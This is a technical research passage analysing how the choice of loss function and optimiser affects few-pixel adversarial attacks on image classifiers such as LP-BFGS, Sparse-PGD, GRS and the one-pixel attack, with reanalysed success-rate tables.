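The size penalty might explain CE's lower success rate. At the original image, changing the chosen features improves the attack's objective only if c times the length of the loss's gradient is greater than 1. CE's gradient may be too short for this on a very confident classifier. If the true class has a probability of 0.9999, its log-odds must change by more than 10 per unit of movement for the attack to start, even with c = 1,000. ResNet-20 gave the highest confidence of the four networks under CE, so its original images may also have had probabilities closer to 1. This explanation fits the shrinking of CE's deficit as k grows, because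 more features make the gradient longer, but the gap has to shrink anyway as both success rates approach 100%.

### How much of this could be noise?

The number of images used to test each attack can be estimated from the published percentages. For ResNet-34 at 100 features, every percentage corresponds to a whole number of images out of 651. This is presumably how many of the 1,000 images the network classified correctly, and the shared total suggests that all the attacks ran on the same images. The same calculation gives totals of about 630 to 900 images for the other tests at 20 and 100 features.

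With 651 images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about two points. If two runs are treated as independent, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.8 to 2.8 points, as shown in the table. These errors are probably too large, because an image that is easy to attack with one loss tends to be easy with the other. A sharper test would count the images on which only one loss succeeded, but Zhang and colleagues published only totals.

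Even with the cautious errors, CE's lead at 100 features is more than six standard errors on NIN and nearly three on both ImageNet networks. At 20 features, its leads on NIN and ResNet-34 are only about six and three images, which is no evidence of a difference. On ResNet-20, none of the five gaps is much larger than two standard errors, but they all point the same way, and Zhang and colleagues appear to have drawn a new sample for each budget. If the five samples are roughly independent, the average deficit of 2.7 points is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

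The 2022 version gives a rough check on these estimates. It reports 58.47% success for the margin loss on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20 with 20 features and the same settings, compared with 59.58% in the revised version. We would expect a difference of about one point from sampling error.

The third loss, the margin of log-probabilities, is the same function as the margin of logits, so any gap between their results is noise. The gap averaged 0.5 points and reached at most 1.5 over the 20 combinations of network and budget up to 100 features. Zhang and colleagues still write that the log-probability version generally outperforms the other two losses on CIFAR-10. It came first on ResNet-20 at three of five budgets, by at most 0.34 points over the margin of logits, but last on NIN at all five.

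With 1,000 features on ResNet-34, the gap between the two identical losses grew to 3.4 points, or 21 of 626 images. One succeeded on 83.87% of images and the other on 87.22%. Tiny numerical differences shouldn't change so many outcomes if the search is working well, so BFGS may not be working well with this loss.

### The same loss with another optimiser

The Carlini–Wagner baseline allows a direct check. Zhang and colleagues restricted it to the same chosen features and gave it the margin loss with the same c, κ and number of iterations. The main difference is that it uses Adam, a form of gradient descent that keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step for each variable. These are the success rates in per cent:

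| Network | k | Margin loss, BFGS | Margin loss, Adam | CE, BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 100 | 97.98 | 98.54 | 96.72 |
| NIN | 100 | 90.05 | 96.97 | 97.45 |
| VGG-19 | 100 | 40.20 | 42.22 | 47.98 |
| ResNet-34 | 100 | 44.55 | 47.93 | 52.23 |
| ResNet-34 | 400 | 76.26 | 85.06 | 89.31 |
| ResNet-34 | 1,000 | 83.87 | 96.17 | 97.60 |

In the last row, CE appears to beat the margin loss by 13.7 points when both use BFGS. Keeping the margin loss but replacing BFGS with Adam closes 12.3 of those points. Adam found adversarial values for at least 77 more images, using the same features and apparently the same images, so BFGS must have missed existing solutions, which is hard to attribute to the margin loss as an objective.

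With 100 features, the share of CE's lead that disappears is 94% on NIN, 44% on ResNet-34 and 26% on VGG-19. The remaining half-point lead on NIN is well within the noise. On the two ImageNet networks, CE with BFGS stayed ahead of the margin loss with Adam at every budget, by 1.0 to 5.8 points. On CIFAR-10, the winner depended on the budget. These results partly support a milder version of the dataset claim, that CE has a modest advantage on these two ImageNet networks and no clear advantage on the CIFAR-10 ones.

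However, no run combined CE with Adam. CE might improve with Adam, as the margin loss did, and regain some of its lead, or it might do worse, since it has no kinks that would hinder BFGS. The three combinations in the table therefore don't show how much of the difference comes from the loss itself and how much from pairing it with a suitable optimiser.

The control has other flaws. The original Carlini–Wagner attack squares the L2 norm in its penalty and LP-BFGS doesn't, though this should matter little at c = 1,000. Each BFGS step includes a line search, so equal numbers of iterations don't mean equal computation. With 1,000 features on ResNet-34, CE with BFGS took about four times as long as the margin loss with Adam. Two hundred steps may also be too few for Adam. Carlini and Wagner ran it for 10,000 steps, and found that 1,000 steps brought it within 5% of its final result for 92% of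 images. They also searched for the smallest c that worked, while Zhang and colleagues kept c at 1,000.

BFGS sometimes outperformed Adam as the optimiser for the margin loss. With 20 features it beat Adam by 4.1 points on ResNet-20, and in the 2022 version it won by 13.5 points on a small digit classifier (48.01% against 34.56%). It fell behind mainly as the number of features grew, and the size of the gap varied widely between networks.

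Carlini and Wagner had earlier compared Adam with standard gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum. All three found solutions of identical quality, but Adam was the fastest. They didn't test BFGS, so the result doesn't cover it. Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*, used an automated search to choose the loss, optimiser and step-size schedule together, which made their attacks stronger. If the best loss depends on the optimiser, a ranking of losses under one optimiser may not hold under another.

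### Why BFGS may struggle with the margin loss

BFGS assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, but the margin loss has kinks, where the gradient jumps. These occur where the top two wrong classes tie and at the cutoff, where the loss goes flat. CE has neither kind of kink, because the softmax shifts weight between classes gradually.

Yu, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2008), in *A Quasi-Newton Approach to Nonsmooth Convex Optimization Problems in Machine Learning*, give a simple example of how BFGS can perform poorly on a nonsmooth function. They minimised 10|x| + |y|, which has kinks wherever x or y is zero. With an approximate line search, BFGS progressed rapidly from (1, 1), then slowed and oscillated heavily around the minimum. With an exact line search, it landed on a kink after one step and failed.

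They saw similar failures on practical problems with the hinge loss, a training loss that goes flat once an example is classified correctly by a large enough margin. A low-memory version of BFGS with an exact line search worked on one dataset and broke down after three iterations on another. On the multiclass hinge loss, which also compares the true class with the strongest wrong class, the method stalled at the usual starting point because the loss has a kink there.

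The comparison with the hinge loss holds at the cutoff but not where wrong classes tie. Training pushes the highest wrong score down, so the hinge loss has valleys at ties, and an optimiser can settle into them. An untargeted attack pushes the highest wrong score up, so its loss, the minimum of Z_y − Z_j over all the wrong classes, has ridges at ties, and descent leads away from a ridge. The cutoff does form a valley, between the steep slope of the margin and the gentle slope of the size penalty. With c = 1,000, the first slope is much steeper than the second.

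In the earlier one-pixel example, the label changes at δ = 0.4. With the LP-BFGS penalty and c = 1,000, the objective δ + 1,000 · max(2 − 5δ, 0) has a slope of −4,999 just before that boundary and +1 after it. From a successful point at δ = 0.41, BFGS steps toward a smaller perturbation. The Wolfe conditions require the slope to change, so the step must cross back over the boundary. They also require the objective to fall, so the step can cross by at most about 0.000002. The objective at the new point is close to its minimum, but the classifier labels the image correctly again. If the search ends there, the attack counts as a failure.

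With many features, a step doesn't have to cross the boundary every time, because the L2 norm is curved. But the algorithm printed in the 2022 version returns the last image it reaches, without checking whether an earlier one succeeded. Implementations of the Carlini–Wagner attack usually keep the best adversarial image found during the search. Returning the last image instead could account for some of the gap between BFGS and Adam, though the margin loss succeeds 98% of the time with BFGS on ResNet-20, which suggests that runs that find an adversarial image and then lose it can't be common on every network. Saving each successful image, or using a small positive κ so that the cutoff lies past the boundary, would show how many such runs there are.

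*BFGS on Convex Nonsmooth Functions* (Xie, 2026) proves that the standard method converges to the minimum for several broad classes of functions with kinks, so a kink doesn't necessarily make BFGS fail. These functions include every norm and u² + |v|, a small test case that had been open since 2018. The proofs cover all valid sequences of steps that never land exactly on a kink.

Xie also constructed functions on which BFGS fails. One is the maximum of four linear functions in two dimensions. BFGS enters a three-step cycle on it, with each cycle about 6% the size of the one before, and converges to a point that isn't a minimum. In other examples, built from curved pieces, BFGS can fail even when it starts arbitrarily close to the true minimum. All these functions are convex, so they have no separate local minima, which isn't guaranteed for the loss in an attack on a neural network. Kinks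 alone can therefore make BFGS stop in the wrong place, but nobody has checked whether this happened in LP-BFGS.

The perturbation sizes offer some evidence that BFGS often stopped early. With 100 features and the margin loss, the average L1 norm of its perturbations was 21% to 80% larger than Adam's across the four networks. Adam's smaller perturbations are unlikely to be the result of succeeding on easier images, because it succeeded on more images on every network, presumably including harder ones.

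### What could explain CE's remaining lead

With Adam, CE beats the margin loss on ImageNet, even though the misalignment argument implies that CE should do worst when there are so many classes.

The confidence figures give a rough idea of how widely the probability was spread. On ResNet-20 with 100 features, the margin loss stopped with the true class and its rival at about 0.44 each, leaving about 0.12 for the other eight classes. CE would then spend roughly 21% of its upward push on classes other than the rival. The same calculation gives the figures below, next to CE's lead over the margin loss with each optimiser:

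| Network | Share of CE's push on other wrong classes | CE's lead, margin loss with BFGS | CE's lead, margin loss with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 21% | −1.3 | −1.8 |
| NIN | 44% | +7.4 | +0.5 |
| ResNet-34 | 65% | +7.7 | +4.3 |
| VGG-19 | 70% | +7.8 | +5.8 |

CE did better, relative to the margin loss, on the networks where it spread its push most widely. This fits the idea that CE's broader push helps when the chosen features can do little to raise the current rival. But with only four networks, there is a one in 24 chance that they would fall in the same order on both quantities even if the two were unrelated. The shares are also averages over successful images only, and the networks differ in many other ways.

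### Choosing the features

Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on ResNet-34 with two other ways of choosing features, picking them at random or taking those with the lowest attribution scores. The success rates in per cent were:

| Features chosen | k | Margin loss, BFGS | Margin loss, Adam | CE, BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 40 | 22.63 | 22.32 | 24.46 |
| Random | 40 | 8.32 | 7.24 | 9.09 |
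| Lowest scores | 40 | 4.48 | 4.17 | 5.40 |
| Highest scores | 400 | 76.26 | 85.06 | 89.31 |
| Random | 400 | 55.56 | 60.66 | 63.81 |
| Lowest scores | 400 | 36.06 | 37.80 | 39.37 |
| Highest scores | 1,000 | 83.87 | 96.17 | 97.60 |
| Random | 1,000 | 76.40 | 93.19 | 94.70 |
| Lowest scores | 1,000 | 55.52 | 68.32 | 69.12 |

CE with BFGS came first in all nine rows, so its lead on this network doesn't depend on integrated gradients. But its advantage over the margin loss with Adam was at most 4.3 points.

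When an attack can change only a few features, the choice of features matters far more than the choice of loss. At 40 features, selecting by attribution instead of at random raised CE's success rate by 15.4 points, while using CE instead of the margin loss added at most 2.1. At 1,000 features, selecting by attribution raised CE's success rate by only 2.9 points, because most random sets already contained enough useful features to fool the network.

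The lowest-scoring features may still be relevant. Attribution scores can be negative, and if Zhang and colleagues ranked them by signed value rather than magnitude, the bottom group would contain features that count against the true label. An attack might exploit these features, which could explain why CE, using 1,000 of the lowest-scoring features, succeeded on 69% of images.

LP-BFGS chooses its features once, from the original image, before it uses the loss. The scores measure support for the true label and don't account for which wrong class is closest to overtaking it. Many other few-pixel attacks use the gradient of the loss to choose which pixels to change, so the loss can affect that choice, which mattered most in this comparison.

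## Using gradients under a fixed pixel budget

Unlike LP-BFGS, most white-box attacks with a fixed pixel budget use the gradient of the loss both to rank the pixels and to decide which way to change their colours. A poor loss can therefore make an attack select the wrong pixels and also assign the wrong colours to well-chosen ones.

### Saliency maps, flat boundaries and projections

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a targeted attack that ranks features by the derivatives of the class scores. For a target class t and a feature x_i, let

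a_i = ∂F_t/∂x_i and b_i = Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i,

where F_j is the network's score for class j. The saliency of the feature is a_i · |b_i| if raising the feature helps the target (a_i > 0) and hurts the other classes combined (b_i < 0). Otherwise it is 0. The attack takes the pair of features with the highest joint saliency, pushes both to their limit and repeats.

JSMA has no explicit loss, but its scores F can be logits or probabilities, and choosing between them plays the same role as choosing a loss. Probabilities sum to one, so b_i = −a_i and the saliency is a_i². The derivative of targeted CE, −log p_t, is −a_i/p_t, and p_t is the same for every feature. The probability version of JSMA therefore ranks features exactly as targeted CE would.

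The logit version of JSMA matches neither CE nor the margin loss. In the cat photograph, the logits are 5 (cat), 3 (dog) and 1 (ship), and the target is dog. Feature A raises dog by 1 and lowers cat by 1. Feature B raises dog by 1 and lowers ship by 3. JSMA gives A a saliency of 1 and B a saliency of 3, although lowering ship achieves almost nothing because its logit is already below dog's. Feature A improves both CE and the margin loss more than B does.

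SparseFool (Modas et al., 2018) first uses a dense attack to find a nearby point where the label changes, and treats the decision boundary there as flat. The direction perpendicular to this flat boundary is the gradient of the difference between two logits, so in effect the attack follows the margin. It then moves one feature at a time towards the boundary, starting with the one that has the steepest gradient, and pushes each as far as the colour range allows. If the label hasn't changed because the real boundary is curved, it starts again from the new point.

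PGD0, by Croce and Hein, is the version of projected gradient descent that keeps to a pixel budget. Its projection erases small changes at each step, so they cannot add up.

Zhong and Liu ran both attacks, along with their own Sparse-PGD, on eight CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist dense L∞ or L2 perturbations. With 20 pixels allowed, the robust accuracies were:

| Attack | Lowest of the eight | Highest of the eight |
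|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 49.4% | 64.2% |
| PGD0 | 17.2% | 31.8% |
| Sparse-PGD (projected version) | 6.3% | 15.8% |

SparseFool doesn't enforce a pixel budget, so its perturbations were cut to 20 pixels afterwards, which puts it at a disadvantage. PGD0 had no such disadvantage to explain its weaker results. Counting restarts and separate attacks on nine target classes, it ran for up to 15,000 steps per image, compared with 10,000 for Sparse-PGD.

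### Sparse-PGD step by step

Sparse-PGD keeps the choice of pixels apart from the choice of colours. It stores a colour change p for every pixel in the image and a mask that is 1 for the k pixels currently in use and 0 for the rest. The perturbation is the product of the two. Because a mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, each pixel also has a continuous score, and the mask selects the k highest scores. One iteration goes as follows:

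1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
2. Move the colour changes p by 0.25 in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip them so that every colour stays valid.
3. For each pixel, multiply the gradient by the stored colour change and add up the three channels. This estimates how much the loss would gain from using that pixel. Multiply by the slope of the sigmoid function at the pixel's score, rescale the whole set of values to a fixed length and add it to the scores.
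4. Put the k pixels with the highest scores in the mask.
5. Stop if the label has changed. If the mask has stayed the same for three iterations, replace all the scores with random ones.

The attack uses random restarts because the mask changes only when two pixels swap places in the ranking, so a long run of small score updates may have no effect.

Step 2 has two versions. The projected version updates the colours of only the k pixels in the mask. The unprojected version multiplies the gradient by the sigmoid of each pixel's score instead of by the mask. The sigmoid is always positive and the step uses only the sign of the result, so this updates every pixel's colour, including those outside the mask. A pixel that later enters the mask already has a plausible colour. Zhong and Liu find that the projected version is better at refining a promising set of pixels and the unprojected version is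 better at exploring new sets. They run both, together with the random search Sparse-RS, in an ensemble called Sparse-AutoAttack, which counts an image as misclassified if any of the three attacks succeeds.

They also added the components one at a time on a CIFAR-10 network trained against L1 perturbations, again with 20 pixels:

| Version | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD0 without restarts | 49.4% |
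| Separate colours and mask | 58.0% |
| Continuous scores added | 33.9% |
| Random restarts added | 18.1% |

Separating the mask from the colours made the attack worse until the scores provided a workable way to change the mask. Varying either step size by a factor of 16 changed the robust accuracy by less than three points.

CE's small gradients are mostly harmless here, because the colour step uses only the gradient's sign and the score step rescales its length. However, to avoid numerical problems, the attack doesn't update the scores when their gradient is shorter than 2 × 10⁻⁸. On a very confident classifier, CE's gradient could be below that threshold from the start. The mask would then stay fixed for three iterations, restart at random and stay fixed again. If the gradient had rounded to zero, the colours wouldn't change either, and Sparse-PGD would only be trying random sets of pixels.

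### Which loss Sparse-PGD uses

In the December 2024 version of their paper, Zhong and Liu use CE. They report that DLR, momentum and adaptive step sizes, all of which help dense attacks, do not improve Sparse-PGD, though they give no figures. The result for DLR is plausible because its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, and Sparse-PGD already discards the gradient's length. DLR could then help only by changing the gradient's direction, and that change apparently didn't help.

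In the journal version, accepted in November 2025, Zhong and Liu repeat both statements and still specify CE, but the official code seems to use a different loss. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran Sparse-PGD with the settings of the code's evaluation script and lists the adaptive loss among them. The code's instructions, which Zhong, Huang and Liu (2024) released with *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models*, name no attack loss and include no record of changes. It is therefore unknown whether the script always used the adaptive loss or, if it switched, when and why.

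The discrepancy probably has little effect on the published results. Both Sparse-PGD papers and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* report robust accuracies for two versions of the attack, with a 20-pixel budget, on what appear to be the same ten CIFAR-10 networks. The resulting 20 pairs of accuracies differ by 0.6 points on average, and 19 differ by 1.2 points or less. The later study used 1,000 or 2,000 test images per network instead of all 10,000, so sampling error alone could produce most of these gaps. Either the two losses perform about equally well in Sparse-PGD, or both sets of figures came from the same loss.

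### The adaptive loss

The adaptive loss, written so that the attack lowers it, is

adaptive loss = m if m < 0.5, and −CE otherwise.

Far from the decision boundary, this loss spreads its upward push over all the wrong classes, as CE does, so the attack can still find the easiest one to reach. Close to the boundary, it puts the whole push on the rival. In the cat example, ship gets 12% of the push at first and none once the margin has fallen to 0.4.

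The adaptive loss is discontinuous where it switches between its two pieces. As the margin falls past 0.5, the loss jumps from −0.47 or lower to 0.5, even though the image has moved closer to misclassification. This doesn't harm Sparse-PGD, which only follows the gradient, but a search that compared values of this loss would reject the step that crosses the threshold. The adaptive loss also doesn't protect against rounding errors, because it uses CE whenever the margin is large.

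### How well a gradient predicts a whole pixel

Suppose an attack gives one unchanged pixel a new colour, shifting its C colour values by a vector v. If g is the gradient of the margin at that pixel, the predicted change in the margin is ⟨g, v⟩, the sum of each derivative times its shift. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* proves that the true change Δm satisfies

|Δm − ⟨g, v⟩| ≤ λC/2,

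where λ limits how fast the pixel's gradient can change as its colour changes. On the way from the old colour to the new one, the gradient drifts by at most λ times the distance covered. Adding up this drift along the path gives an error of at most λ‖v‖²/2, and since no colour value can move by more than 1, ‖v‖² is at most C.

The gradient at the starting point becomes less reliable as the step gets longer. For example, suppose a pixel has red 0.2, green 0.5 and blue 0.9, and the margin's derivatives are −3, 1 and 0.5. Following the gradient means raising red to 1 and lowering the other two to 0, for a predicted drop in the margin of 2.4 + 0.5 + 0.45 = 3.35. The error could be as large as 1.5λ, so the bound guarantees a drop only if λ is below 2.2. A dense attack that may move each value by 8/255 has a predicted drop of only 0.14 at this pixel, but its error is at most 0.0015λ, so a drop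 is guaranteed for any λ up to about 95.

Nobody has estimated λ for these networks, and most of them are smooth only in pieces, so the bound explains what can go wrong without predicting how often it does. The researchers therefore measured the errors directly. They ran a search on 12 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet networks and paused it before step 1,000. On images that the search had not yet broken, they tried every possible single-pixel addition and every removal, and compared the predicted changes in the margin with the real ones. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean a perfect prediction and 0 a useless one:

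| Networks | Adding a pixel: predicted and true change | Removing a pixel: predicted and true ranking | Gradient's colour is the best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine CIFAR-10, trained against dense attacks | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 | 26–36% |
| One CIFAR-10, undefended | −0.09 | 0.14 | 23% |
| Two CIFAR-10, trained against Sparse-PGD | −0.29 and −0.13 | −0.15 and −0.14 | 13% and 11% |
| Four ImageNet, trained against dense attacks | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.63 to 0.65 | 15–23% |
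| One ImageNet, undefended | −0.21 | 0.43 | 21% |

The last column refers to the eight extreme colours a pixel can take, with red, green and blue each at 0 or 1. A random guess would pick the best one 12.5% of the time.

The gradient poorly predicted the effect of adding new pixels on every network, and on several its predictions were misleading. The errors were often worst for the pixels with the highest predicted gains. On two of the ImageNet networks, the top 0.1% of pixels had an average predicted margin change of about −0.08, but using them raised the margin by 0.02 on one network and 0.05 on the other. The gradient predicted removals better on ImageNet, where it identified fairly well which pixels in the current set were contributing least.

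These figures come from images on which the attack had still not succeeded after hundreds of steps, so they may understate how well gradients work on easy images. On the nine CIFAR-10 networks in the first row, pixels drawn using the gradient led to an improvement 2.9 to 10.8 times as often as random ones before step 100. Before step 1,000, they did so only 2.1 to 4.6 times as often.

### Letting the gradient propose and the margin decide

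Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), the attack in the same paper, uses the gradient only to suggest changes. It starts from k random pixels with random colours. Each step then does the following:

1. For every pixel outside the current set, compute the largest drop in the loss that the gradient predicts, as in the example with red, green and blue above.
2. For every pixel in the set, compute how much the gradient suggests it is contributing.
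3. Draw some pixels to add, favouring high predicted gains, and equally many to remove, favouring low contributions. The attack swaps 80% of the set at first and only one or two pixels at a time near the end.
4. Give the new pixels the extreme colours that the gradient's sign indicates.
5. Compute the true margin of the new image. Keep the swap if the margin has fallen, and undo it otherwise.

After the attack proposes a pixel, it can't propose that pixel again until it accepts a swap, because the gradient, and therefore the ranking, stays the same until then.

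The gradient in steps 1 to 4 comes from the adaptive loss, while step 5 always uses the margin. A misleading gradient can therefore waste steps but never make the image worse. With 10,000 steps, GRS was stronger than Sparse-AutoAttack or within one point of it in 17 of 18 settings, and significantly stronger in eight. It needed less than half of Sparse-AutoAttack's maximum computation.

A temperature T controls how strongly the draw favours high-ranked pixels. The attack draws a pixel with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the pixel's predicted gain in standard deviations from the average. At a very high T every pixel is equally likely, and at a very low T the attack always picks the top one. GRS uses T = 4 for additions and T = 1 for removals, so it follows the removal ranking, which is more reliable, more closely. Lowering the temperature for additions from 4 to 1 weakened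 the attack, raising robust accuracy from 7.4% to 13.0% and from 7.8% to 11.0% on the two ImageNet networks used for tuning.

A high temperature also limits the damage from a bad ranking. Suppose the gains follow a bell curve and the helpful pixels average half a standard deviation below the mean, so the gradient points the wrong way. The paper's lower bound is then exp(−0.5/T − 1/(2T²)). At T = 4, the attack proposes a helpful pixel at least 86% as often as a blind search would. At T = 1, the guarantee falls to 37%. Real gains have more extreme values than a bell curve, especially on ImageNet, so the actual guarantees are weaker.

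### Changing the loss in the gradient

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* includes one of the few controlled tests of a loss in a few-pixel attack that also chooses its pixels. The researchers replaced the adaptive loss with CE when computing the gradient and left everything else alone, including the use of the margin to accept or reject swaps. They did this in a basic version of GRS, which uses T = 4 for removals as well, may propose the same pixel repeatedly and spends a quarter of its steps adjusting colours. A separate test made the final version accept every swap, as Sparse-PGD does. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, with five pixels allowed on the undefended network and 20 on the others:

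| CIFAR-10 network | Basic, adaptive loss | Basic, CE | Basic, no gradient | Final | Final, every swap accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 5.8 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 17.5 |
| Trained against L∞ (Gowal) | 4.3 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 4.6 | 26.1 |
| Trained against L∞ (Sehwag) | 5.3 | 5.5 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 25.6 |
| Trained against L2 (Sehwag) | 6.3 | 6.7 | 12.2 | 6.4 | 24.4 |
| Trained against Sparse-PGD | 58.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 58.0 | 87.2 |

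Switching to CE raised robust accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 points, and none of the differences is statistically significant. With 2,000 test images per network, each difference amounts to two to eight images. Repeating the basic attack with new random numbers changed its results by about as much. All five differences favour the adaptive loss, but five differences would all favour the same loss by chance one time in 16. The adaptive loss may therefore have a true advantage of a few tenths of a point, but a large advantage is unlikely, because other changes were significant in the same test at differences as small as 0.8 points.

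Removing the gradient lowered the attack's success rate by 1.3 to 5.9 percentage points, and cross-entropy (CE) kept 85–97% of the gradient's benefit. The rule for accepting swaps mattered far more than the gradient or the choice of loss. Accepting every swap lowered the success rate by 11.5 to 29.2 points.

A simplified model in the paper shows why the acceptance rule matters so much. Suppose 50 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image are helpful, and an attack with a budget of 20 pixels needs ten of them at once. An attack that picks pixels at random but keeps only improvements finds the ten one by one in about 300 steps. If it accepts every change, it has to select all ten by chance at once, which takes at least 70 million steps on average.

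This also bears on why Sparse-PGD does so badly on networks trained against it. Zhong and Liu blame the pixel budget, because forcing each step back to k pixels can take the attack far from the direction of the gradient. The GRS results suggest that accepting every step is the larger problem. On the network in the last row, GRS used the same kind of gradient and broke far more images than Sparse-PGD, but lost that advantage when it had to accept every swap. The quality of the gradient doesn't fully explain the results either. On this network, the researchers' measurements showed no sign that the gradient could help with any single change, but the final version beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points, which they list as unexplained.

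It makes sense that the loss matters so little in this attack. A few-pixel attacker can use any colour, so GRS needs the gradient only for the direction in which to move a value, not the distance. GRS also needs only a rough ranking to choose pixels, and the loose random draw reduces the effect of any mistakes in that ranking. It then uses the true margin to reject swaps that don't work. LP-BFGS has none of these safeguards, since it follows the loss on every move and uses it to decide how far to go.

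### Where the loss could still matter

The test compared CE with the adaptive loss, which is identical to CE until the margin drops below 0.5. On an image that starts with a large margin, both attacks draw their proposals from the same gradient for much of the search. The results show that switching to the margin near the boundary adds little, but they don't show how an attack would perform using the margin's gradient from the start. The correlations don't show this either, because the researchers measured only predictions of the margin, not how well the CE gradient predicts changes in it.

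The five networks in the loss comparison all have ten classes. CE and the margin can disagree more when there are 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, but the researchers didn't repeat the comparison when they tested GRS on ImageNet. They also didn't repeat it with the final version of GRS, which follows the ranking of removals more closely, so a misleading ranking might reduce its performance more.

An attack with 10,000 steps has time to recover from many bad proposals, which may also hide a difference between the losses. When Zhong and Liu use Sparse-PGD to train more robust networks, it gets only 20 steps per image, so a loss that leads to good pixels sooner could help more. Sparse-PGD also accepts every step, so it cannot undo a bad one. Running it with CE, the margin loss and the adaptive loss on the same images would show how much the choice of loss matters, but neither version of its paper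 includes this comparison.

None of the five networks is known to have logits extreme enough to make the CE gradient vanish. On a network that did, CE and the adaptive loss, which starts with CE, would both leave GRS choosing pixels and colours from a gradient that was zero or only rounding error. GRS would still reject every swap that raised the margin, so it would be close to a blind random search. The margin loss would give it a usable gradient from the first step.

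## Attacks that see only the classifier's scores

A score-based attacker has no gradient to follow, so it uses the loss only to choose which of two altered images to keep. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes lowering the margin as the typical way to model score-based attacks, whatever limit they place on the perturbation. Some few-pixel attacks rank images by the margin, others by cross-entropy (CE) or a plain probability.

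### Only the order of the images matters

Most of these attacks are greedy, meaning they keep a new image only if its loss is lower than the lowest so far. Replacing the loss L with g(L), where g is any strictly increasing function, doesn't change which of two images has the lower loss. With the same random numbers, a greedy search therefore tries the same images, keeps the same ones and succeeds after the same number of queries.

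Searching for a lower true-class probability is therefore the same as searching for a higher CE. The factor 1 − p_y, which shrinks CE's gradient when the classifier is confident, has no effect here. κ also has no effect if the attack stops at the first wrong label, because the margin doesn't reach the cutoff before then.

Saturation can still hinder the search through rounding. Images whose CE rounds to 0 all tie, so a greedy search rejects every candidate until a single step happens to lower the margin enough to make CE nonzero. A margin computed from logits still differs between these images. But if a service reports only probabilities rounded to three decimals, any true-class probability above 0.9995 appears as 1.000 and the runner-up as 0.000, so both losses are the same for all such images.

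Rounding aside, CE and the margin lead to different searches only when they put two images in opposite orders, which can't happen with two classes. With three classes it can:

| | Cat (true class) | Dog | Ship | CE | Margin | p_y − p_r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Image B | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

If the search currently holds image A, an attack using the margin of logits accepts B, but an attack using CE or the margin of probabilities (last column) rejects it. It therefore matters whether an attacker computes the margin from logits or from probabilities.

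Neither order is right in general. In image B, dog's score is only 0.25 below cat's, but ship's is too far below to overtake it. In image A, dog and ship are each 0.29 below cat, so a random change could succeed by moving either one above cat.

A misclassified image can get a worse CE score than a correctly classified one, so an attack that uses CE also has to check each candidate's label, or it may discard a successful adversarial image.

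### The one-pixel attack

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) showed that changing a single pixel is often enough to fool a classifier. The attack uses differential evolution to search for the change. Each candidate is five numbers: the pixel's x and y coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The search starts with 400 random candidates. In each round, it creates 400 new ones by combining randomly chosen existing candidates, and each new candidate replaces its parent if it has a better score. The search runs for at most 100 rounds.

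Targeted attacks use the target class's probability as the score, and untargeted attacks use the true class's probability. Because the attack only compares scores, using the corresponding cross-entropy (CE) loss instead would give the same search.

Su and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 networks. Their better-known results come from a version of the test set released by the competition site Kaggle, which includes blurred, rotated and noisy images, and they didn't exclude images that the networks already got wrong. They later repeated the attack on the original test set, using only correctly classified images:

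| Network | Success, Kaggle images | Confidence | Success, original images | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.7% | 0.79 | 22.6% | 0.57 |
| NIN | 72.9% | 0.75 | 35.2% | 0.60 |
| VGG-16 | 63.5% | 0.65 | 31.4% | 0.54 |

On AlexNet, an ImageNet network, the attack succeeded on 16.0% of 150 images with an average confidence of 0.23. Su and colleagues attribute the low confidence to the score, which rewards lowering the true class's probability without favouring any one wrong class. That is plausible, but they didn't test another score, and changing one pixel out of 51,529 may not be enough to push an image far past the decision boundary.

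On the original CIFAR-10 images, they also compared one untargeted search with separate searches for all nine wrong classes. The nine searches found a successful pixel for 22.7%, 32.0% and 30.3% of images on the three networks, which matches the untargeted search to within the sampling error of three to four points. The untargeted search needed at most about 40,000 queries per image, while the nine targeted searches together could use 135,000. So the attacker lost little here by raising CE without choosing a target, at least with only ten classes. The comparison gives no information about the margin.

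### Random search with Sparse-RS

Sparse-RS, by Croce and colleagues, replaces the population with a single image and works as follows:

1. Choose k pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour, with red, green and blue each set to 0 or 1.
2. Query the classifier and compute the loss.
3. Restore some of the changed pixels to their original colours, and give the same number of new pixels random extreme colours.
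4. Query the classifier again. Keep the swap if the loss has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the attack succeeds or runs out of queries.

The starting swap fraction, which is 0.3 for untargeted attacks on ImageNet, controls how many pixels the attack swaps. The attack swaps half that fraction at first, or about eight pixels out of 50, and by query 4,000 it swaps only one at a time. The early swaps explore widely, and the later ones refine a promising set of pixels.

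On ImageNet, with the margin for untargeted attacks and the CE of the target class for targeted ones, the success rates on correctly classified images were:

| Attack | Loss | Pixels | Query limit | VGG-16-BN | ResNet-50 | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Margin | 50 | 10,000 | 97.6% | 94.6% | 88 and 150 |
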